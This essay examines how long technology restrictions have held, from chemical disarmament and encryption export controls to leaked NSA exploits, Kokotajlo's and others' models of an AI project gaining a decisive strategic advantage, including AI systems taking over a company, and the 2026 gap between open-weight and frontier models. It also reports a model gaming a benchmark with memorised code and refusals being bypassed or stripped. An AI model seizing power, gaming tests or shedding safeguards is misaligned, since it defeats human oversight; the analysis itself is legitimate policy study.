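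On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapon in the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Only four states remained outside the convention.

Chemical disarmament was a great success, but it is poor evidence that governments can deny a technology to those who want it. The owners gave up their weapons but kept their chemists and chemical industries, and most could make such weapons again. The United States and Russia also gave up fairly little, because well-equipped troops can protect themselves against gas and both countries had nuclear weapons.

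A state that has given up its chemical weapons may still keep or make small amounts. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (October 2026), Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accused Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations.

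### What Syria kept

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. A sarin attack the month before had killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. But government forces went on to use sarin and chlorine, as Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* describes. Chlorine would have been hard to remove in any case because it has many ordinary uses, including water treatment.

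The inspectors knew that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was unreliable. They had identified 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let them visit places they could not enter before. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reports.

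Syria destroyed 42 unfilled bombs under supervision that August. In early November, inspectors identified more equipment that was probably connected with chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia, Assad's former ally, says it has "reasonable doubts" about findings against his government.

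Destroying 1,300 tonnes probably prevented some attacks, but we can't know how many. Inspectors learned how much a government had hidden only after its defeat, as in Iraq after the 1991 war.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, American law classified strong encryption as a munition because officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from surveillance. Companies that wanted to sell software abroad usually had to weaken its encryption.

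The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, of which there are 2^40, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a test message in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, of which there are 2^88 times as many. Searching all of those with the same machines would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

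People outside the United States could get strong encryption despite American export controls. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The export rules covered software but exempted printed books, so volunteers printed the source code of a later version, took the books to Europe and scanned them into computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries in 1999. The American government removed most of the controls in January 2000, after software companies had complained for years about lost sales.

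The controls did have some effect while they lasted. Most people use whatever security comes with a product, so many foreign customers had weak encryption even though a stronger program was free. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

Secrecy had failed to contain another part of the technology even earlier. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ classified the work, but by 1977 American academics had discovered and published the same main ideas without knowing that GCHQ's work existed. GCHQ acknowledged its discovery only in 1997.

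### Stolen hacking tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, also writes programs that exploit flaws in other people's software. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of these programs. Nobody has publicly established who the members were or how they got the programs. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools. A CIA programmer had stolen the documents the year before.

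One NSA tool, EternalBlue, could break into computers running Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years when the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Four weeks later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second program, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. Both governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

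Others can get a hacking tool without stealing it from its owner, because using it may put a copy on the victim's computer. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group had probably captured them during an American attack.

A software company can also copy a defence at almost no cost. Microsoft, reportedly warned by the NSA, released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. The patch protected computers against EternalBlue, but it had to be installed on millions of machines, and many organisations had not done so. Attackers needed only one working copy of the tool to target the machines that remained unpatched.

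### The restricted technologies compared

The table lists technologies that people have tried to restrict. Its ratings are rough judgements, and its categories overlap, since tacit knowledge is one reason a technology is hard to copy. These few famous cases can't establish how much each factor matters. But restrictions seldom lasted long against people who wanted a technology and could copy it without scarce materials or rare skills. Chemical weapons had only a weak chokepoint, but they became rarer, mainly because most of their owners agreed to give them up.

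| Technology | Chokepoint | Tacit knowledge | Ease of copying | Rival suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Uncertain | High | Hard, even with a captured sample | None known | Secret for centuries, then lost |
| British textile machinery | Weak | High at first | Moderate with skilled workers | Few at first | Spread despite the ban |
| Firearms in North America and New Zealand | Powder and shot | Low for use, higher for manufacture | Easy to buy, hard to make | Many | Spread, but buyers depended on supplies |
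| Stealth fighters | Engines, materials and test facilities | Very high | Hard, even with stolen data | Few | China followed about two decades later |
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High | Basic design easier than material | Few, but some helped allies | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Weak | High | Hard in practice | Few known | Some secret state programmes; Aum Shinrikyo failed |
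| Chemical weapons | Weak | Moderate | Moderate for states | Many for ingredients | Most owners gave them up; Syria hid and used some |
| Strong encryption | None | Low for users | Very easy | Many | Export controls failed within about a decade |
| NSA hacking tools | None | Low once written | Very easy | Other governments and criminals | Secret for years, then reused within weeks |

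## When does a leader keep a technology to itself, and how long can the lead last?

Restrictions on technologies that rivals could copy cheaply have rarely lasted long. But if progress is fast enough, even a short lead might be decisive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI developed gradually and in many places at once. He was responding to people who expected AI development to resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with innovations spreading through trade and theft. They said one project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined.

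### Publishing and hoarding

In Kokotajlo's model, several projects make innovations, each at its own rate. A project can either hoard an innovation or publish it for everyone to use. Each project can use all the published innovations plus those it has hoarded, so the project that has hoarded the most is ahead, however much the others produce in total.

Suppose a leader makes 12 innovations a year and two followers make 10 each. They all start with the same 100 public innovations, and no two projects discover the same thing. The leader hoards all its innovations, while the followers publish theirs. After five years the followers have published 100 innovations, so each of them can use 200. The leader can use those 200 and the 60 it has hoarded, for a total of 260. Although the followers together made 20 innovations a year to the leader's 12, they are 60 behind and would need another three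 years to reach 260.

Now suppose each of the leader's secrets leaks after a year. By the end of the fifth year, 48 of the 60 have leaked, so the followers are 12 behind. The gap stays at 12 from then on, because each year 12 secrets leak and the leader makes 12 new ones. The followers also gain 32 innovations a year instead of 20, so they would need about four and a half months to reach the leader's present position.

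| What the projects do | Leader's stock after five years | Each follower's stock | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader hoards and the followers publish | 260 | 200 | 60 |
| The same, but secrets leak after a year | 260 | 248 | 12 |
| All three hoard | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| The followers share with each other but not with the leader | 160 | 200 | −40 |

Most of the leader's advantage in the first case comes from the followers' openness. If the followers hoard too, the lead falls from 60 to 10. If they pool their work and shut the leader out, the leader falls behind. Independent discovery would also shorten the lead, as happened when American academics reinvented the encryption methods that GCHQ had classified.

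### Decisive strategic advantage

Ngo's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) gives its definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with such an advantage might choose not to use it, but one that used it could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

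In some past technology races that Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Comin and Hobijn measured much longer lags, of decades, because they compared the inventor with the average country rather than with a rival racing for the same goal.

Whether a lag of this size matters depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, a transition often called takeoff. If the second project is six months behind and takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the second project begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects overlap for nine and a half years. Bostrom adds that progress may accelerate during takeoff, so a project that began only slightly later could still be far less capable when the leader finished.

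Paul Christiano disagrees in a guest contribution to Grace's guide, arguing that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through one side in a war, because they are more useful on a larger scale. A small group therefore tends to sell or lease its technology. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

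One reader objected that a project does not need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Another pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards conquered large American empires, though they had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI system could find human allies too. Christiano thinks governments are more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm is to steal from others.

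Under the stricter definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Against a nuclear power, the actor would also have to prevent retaliation or make the damage bearable. A country that could destroy 95 per cent of a rival's missiles might still lose several cities to the remaining missiles.

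The same essay distinguishes capabilities that still work when rivals know about them from those that work only in secret. A leader can reveal the first kind and use it to coerce rivals with threats. But if a hidden swarm of drones would be useless once its target knew to look for it, the owner has to keep it secret until it attacks. The leader then has a reason to hide even the technology's existence, unlike that of the American bomb, which was public knowledge after Hiroshima.

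### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo estimates how many years ahead a country must be for its lead to be decisive by comparing great powers with the world of earlier decades. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

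Kokotajlo argues that nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution because there were always several leading powers keeping one another in check, but that a thirty-year lead over all the others would have been enough. If progress were ten times as fast, three years would bring as much change as thirty did then. If it were a hundred times as fast, the same change would take less than four months. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over in such a future at 30 per cent or more.

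He says he is no historian, and the comparison with the past is open to doubt. In 1910, the German army of 1939 would have found no suppliers for many of its spare parts and would soon have run short of fuel. Better weapons also don't guarantee control. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in 2001 and drove them from power within weeks, but the Taliban were governing Afghanistan again twenty years later.

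If research runs ten times as fast, a three-year lead in weapon designs equals thirty years at the earlier pace. Three years might still not be decisive, even if thirty would have been before, because armies also need factories and training. If those speed up less than research does, the three-year lead will produce less than thirty years' worth of better weapons.

Kokotajlo's own scenario is also more doubtful than his wording suggests. In his scenario, spying, sales and leaks cut the leader's advantage to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

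### Leaks, money and coalitions

The size of the lead depends heavily on whether secrets would leak faster as research sped up. In the earlier example, if everyone innovated ten times as fast but the leader's secrets still leaked after a year, the leader would be 120 innovations ahead instead of 12. If secrets also leaked ten times as fast, the lead would stay at 12.

Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little, because the projects would still consist of people working in companies and governments. He cites the Soviet Union, which took four years to match the American bomb despite having spies inside the project. But Soviet scientists also had to wait for uranium, and someone who steals software has no such wait if they already have suitable computers. Kokotajlo has since told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies say China has probably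 penetrated them already, which counts against his assumption.

A hoarder also needs money. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason why a leading project couldn't live on such support for about five years. But his scenario has an economy growing extraordinarily fast. If rivals sell their innovations and double their research budgets every year, they will have eight times as much to spend after three years, while a hoarder on a fixed allowance will have the same as before. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.

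A company may be able to earn money from a technology while keeping it secret, as search engine companies do, because customers can use the service without seeing how it works.

Followers could also form a coalition, as in the last row of the table. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo because AI research depends on a few rare people talking face to face. A large coalition would also have more members who could leak its work to the leader. He also replies that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This defends his claim that one project could dominate, but access would depend greatly on whether that project is a single company or an alliance of most of the world's countries.

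### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he says his "big mistake" was to confuse a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

The time a follower needs to catch up is the number of ideas it lacks divided by the number it gains each year. A follower that is 60 ideas behind and gains 20 a year needs three years. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 200 a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep 600 ideas to itself instead of 60.

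This also limits how much a leader gains from faster progress. When technology improves faster, a lag of the same length leaves the follower further behind. But if the follower's work speeds up as much as the leader's, the lag shrinks by the same factor, and the leader's technology is no further ahead than before.

The leader could still lengthen its lead if it did a large share of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public sources. The public ideas help the leader and its rival equally. Suppose the leader starts 60 ideas, or three years, ahead, and 200 new ideas a year then become public. Each year the leader also makes about 22 ideas of its own and keeps them secret. After three years it is 127 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk to about seven and a half months.

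If the leader makes 30 per cent of its new ideas in-house, it adds about 86 ideas a year to its hoard. After three years it is about 317 ideas ahead, or 19 months. Kokotajlo estimates that a decisive lead at this speed would be three years. The leader would reach that after a little more than six years, or after 24 years if it made only 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house. These figures don't account for the possibility that a project with more ideas also makes new ones faster, which would help the leader.

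Kokotajlo concludes that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, so a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely AI research is spread. He still thinks one is possible, and guesses that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain it. He also thinks a company could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, even if it had no hope of defeating one in a war. He usually has in mind a company that its own AI systems have already taken over.

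Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. So the two disagree less about whether secrecy can produce a decisive lead than about how big the leader has to be at the start.

### Attacking to keep a lead

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may attack before that happens. Bas and Coe's bargaining model, which helps explain the Musket Wars in New Zealand, shows when attacking would benefit the leader. The full model has no fixed end, but a two-round version is enough to show the logic.

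Suppose a leader and a follower divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds, such as the income from a territory. The leader has a new weapon, and the follower will have it too by the second round with probability *d*. If they fight in the first round, the leader wins with probability *p* and the winner takes the prize in both rounds. War costs each side *c* per round, so fighting in the first round is worth 2(*p* − *c*) to the leader.

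To avoid a war, the follower can offer at most the whole prize in the first round. If it still has no weapon in the second, suppose that it offers everything again. If it has got the weapon, the leader's chance of winning a war falls to *q*, and the follower will demand a better deal. The leader can then keep only *q* + *c*, because the follower would rather fight than let it have more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + *c*) to the leader, and it will attack if war is worth more:

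*d*(1 − *q* − *c*) > 2(1 − *p* + *c*)

The left side is what the leader expects to lose in the second round because the weapon may spread. The right side is what it gives up by going to war instead of having the whole prize in both rounds. If *p* is 95 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent and *c* is 0.05, the leader attacks when the follower has more than about a 44 per cent chance of getting the weapon. If war costs each side 0.15 per round instead, the leader never attacks, even if the follower is certain to get the weapon.

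The follower would promise not to use its new strength, since a war would hurt it too. But nothing would hold it to the promise once it had the weapon, and it can offer no more than the whole prize. The war happens because the follower cannot make a binding commitment, and it can happen even if both sides know all the probabilities.

In Bas and Coe's full model, the loss of the advantage is permanent, so a smaller risk is enough to cause a war. With the first set of numbers, and if both sides value each round at 90 per cent of the one before, the leader attacks when the follower's chance of getting the weapon is only about 3 per cent per round. Any such war also requires the fall in the leader's chance of winning to be larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

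The follower's chance of getting the weapon in a given year usually rises as its scientists and spies make progress. The leader then has a reason to wait, because it can put off war while the risk is still low. Suppose the leader will attack only in a year when the risk is above 44 per cent, and the risk is 5, 10, 20 and 60 per cent in four successive years. It will wait for three years, during which the follower has about a 32 per cent chance of getting the weapon.

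This gives the follower a strong reason to hide its progress. A leader that could see every step would know when the follower was about to succeed and could attack just before. Without that information, the leader can only guess at a range of many years, and it may never think the danger urgent enough to attack. Inspections can prevent a war if they show that the follower is making slow progress, but they can provoke one if they show that it is close to succeeding.

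War can break out even before either side has the weapon, if one side is much more likely to get it first. Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but Israel's was far ahead, so Egypt had a reason to attack before Israel finished. On this account, Israel feared an attack on its reactor at Dimona and struck first. Historians dispute how much the nuclear programme mattered, and Bas and Coe don't claim to settle this.

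They expect such early wars to be rare when nobody knows what the next important technology will be, since most new technologies only modestly change the balance of power. War is more likely when everyone can see which technology is coming and expects it to be decisive. If governments came to believe this about advanced AI, a follower might sabotage the leader's computers before the leader had anything to withhold. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports a similar argument and notes that AI projects are currently quite vulnerable to sabotage.

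### Why Truman waited

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own bomb. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote a note to himself that included the words "drop one on Stalin". Senior officials in his administration seriously considered a preventive war, but Truman never started one.

Historians usually say the United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme because it had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and didn't know enough about the programme to destroy it with a limited strike. Others stress the moral objection to an unprovoked attack that might have killed millions of civilians.

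Bas and Coe reply that the lack of preparation needs explaining too. After the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, the United States built up its forces within about two years. It could have done the same from 1946 to 1948 if it had thought the matter urgent. But American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by about 1953 and thought there was only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. They had little information about the Soviet programme and didn't know how far spies had penetrated the American one, and some analysts believed the United States had cornered the supply of uranium. American leaders may have thought they could safely postpone the expense and the decision.

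The Soviet Union also hid its progress, as a follower in the model should. It delayed its first test until it had enough material for more bombs, so that it would not reveal its success while still vulnerable.

Bas and Coe acknowledge that they cannot tell from their model which explanation is right, because the evidence for high costs also fits a decision to wait. Later events suggest that cost mattered too. By the early 1950s the Soviet Union was known to have the technology, but the United States was still far ahead in bombs and bombers, and several senior officers favoured a preventive war. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected the idea, saying there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

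### Sharing in return for restraint

Bas and Coe assume that the two sides cannot enforce an agreement to keep a weapon from spreading. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the two sides would keep an agreement without enforcement if the leader shared some of its knowledge with the follower. Their model, published as a preliminary draft, describes two states that pursue AI research.

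Each state has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader's is larger. In each period a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery at the frontier might be the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, while the loser suffers a loss.

Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, they return to racing permanently. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both sides suffer fewer accidents. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and doesn't share it.

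According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards for coming first are high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager work out one case in detail:

| Gap in pieces of knowledge | Would the leader share? | Would the follower hold back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

At a gap of 1, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it has no reason to share its technology in return for the follower's restraint.

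In this case the loser's payoff falls by 4 per period. If it falls by only 1, the agreement fails at every gap, because the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share anything. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make sharing more likely. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap can prevent a race by itself, because a follower that is far behind may give up. But if they are worth a great deal, the agreement fails at every gap, because both sides want the discoveries too much to keep it.

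A gap of two pieces of knowledge doesn't correspond to any number of months, so we can't use the model to judge whether a current lead is the right size. Other cases allow a wider range of gaps. A follower gets something only because it could otherwise catch up, and that reason should carry over to real rivals.

The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but this sometimes fails where sharing would succeed. If the follower takes the money and stops its research, it falls further behind each year until it is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal or leave it early. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the agreement.

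Either side might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager find that agreements can survive in some cases even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing research, or the follower can't see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck in the leader's research can then end the deal, because the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating.

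Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return, and some of them were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised countries without the bomb help with peaceful nuclear technology.

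This broadly fits the model. The countries closest to a bomb had the most bargaining power, and they got civilian technology but not the weapon. But the United States also protected many of them and could threaten to withdraw that protection, so we can't tell how much of their restraint was due to the technology. At least one historian denies that the treaty was such a bargain. Some research finds that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek weapons, which is a risk for any leader sharing knowledge that has military uses.

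A follower may sometimes hold back from using a risky technology even without a deal. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can use a new technology before they have learned to control its risks. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

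Kokotajlo now favours openness between rivals. *AI 2040*, a policy plan he wrote with many co-authors, has the United States and China be extremely transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race, according to Lawfare. Bas and Coe's model suggests that two governments could reassure each other by opening their laboratories while both were far from a decisive technology, but that if they waited until one was close, the other might learn from the inspections that it had to act at once.

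## Who can use the most capable AI systems today?

As of December 2026, anyone who can pay for a subscription can use some of the frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Customers send requests over the internet to models running on the developer's computers, so the developer can screen requests and cut off customers. People can also download open-weight models, which trail those models by some months, and run them without anyone's permission. But developers offer some versions of their best models only to approved partners, and they may have better models that nobody outside their companies has used.

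### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI compares models by a single score that combines their results on many tests. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best model in the world scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model.

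This method is generous to open-weight models. The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If they had required its estimated score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. They also measured the lag from the last day an older model was unbeaten, not from its release. Suppose a company releases the world's best model in January and nobody beats it until May. An open-weight model that matches it in July is two months behind by this method, but six months behind counting from the release.

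In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also asked models to attack simulated computer networks. In one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was almost seven months older.

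AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and were too few for a precise comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's later estimate of a six to seven month lag in hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

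| Test | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general score | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking score | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures roughly support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that the gap is a few months at most. But models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,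 study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

Other tests show a much smaller gap, or none. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the testing company Vals's hacking tasks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's best hacking model. In a November test by the security firm A Security, another DeepSeek model found 93 per cent of the planted flaws, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that this doesn't make the Chinese models better in general, and the test included no model from Anthropic. A test also can't show much of a gap between the best model and the others when several models complete most of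 its tasks.

Models sometimes do well on tests because the answers were in their training data. The security company Irregular planted flaws in public software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use memorised answers, so this doesn't necessarily raise open-weight models' scores more. But Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

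### Models used only inside companies

These comparisons cover only models that outside testers can use or that developers have reported on. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system, which has no overall score.

If a company uses a model privately for three months, and an open-weight model matches it four months after its release, the real lag is seven months. We can't add the private months to the published figures because we don't know how long each company keeps its models to itself. Those months matter for AI-made technology because the company can use the model for research before anyone else can.

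The published lags are also a poor guide to what one person can run at home, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Someone who uses only their own computer may therefore be a year behind the frontier, compared with a few months for someone who rents a larger machine.

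### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their advantage. Their model relates a developer's spending on training, *i*, to the performance of the resulting AI model, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ gives the number of calculations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those calculations produce. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

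As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. So when an improvement lets a small company match last year's best model, a large company can use it to build a better one.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in calculations per dollar about every two years, and that the calculations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months. Over four years the cost would fall about 160-fold, which is close to the actual fall from $1,000 to $5.

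Suppose a large company spends a hundred times as much on training as a small one. After the large company reaches some capability, the cost of reaching it must fall a hundredfold before the small one can afford it. At this rate, that takes about three years and seven months. By then the large company can also get a hundred times as much for its money, so it is still as far ahead. If the large company doubled its spending every two years while the small company's stayed the same, the small company would be about four years and nine months behind after four years.

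The measured lags are much shorter than this, partly because the developers of the best open-weight models aren't small companies. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The two models score similarly on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as many calculations, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Algorithms for language models may be improving faster than those for image recognition did. Developers who are behind can also save money by training their models on the answers of better ones.

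The calculation also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. But someone who could never afford to train GLM-5.3 can download it or pay for each use of a closed model. Spies may also steal a model's parameters. However, leading developers have become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

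The leaders' advantage also depends on the task. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds little and followers can catch up. In stock trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model may win most of the time. When a new capability first appears, only the largest investors are likely to have it, so they may have a monopoly for a while.

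The price of using AI for tasks it can already do is also falling. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. The lower price also doesn't help users with tasks that only the leader's model can do.

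### Models that developers restrict

Anthropic has released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is for approved users. OpenAI sells the public a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gives only a small group access to the model's full hacking abilities.

At first, Google let only a very limited group focused on defence against hackers test Gemini 4 Argon, as Schenck (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Less than two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it. Consumers need one of Google's paid AI plans, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

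Even paying customers can't get all the information a model could provide. Developers train their models to decline some dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and many also use separate programs to screen questions and answers. AI systems therefore already withhold some knowledge from people, but they do so because their developers decided they should. Users can usually see when a model has refused and can look for the answer elsewhere.

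Refusals are much weaker in open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can change them. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, and the modified model could still do most of its normal work.

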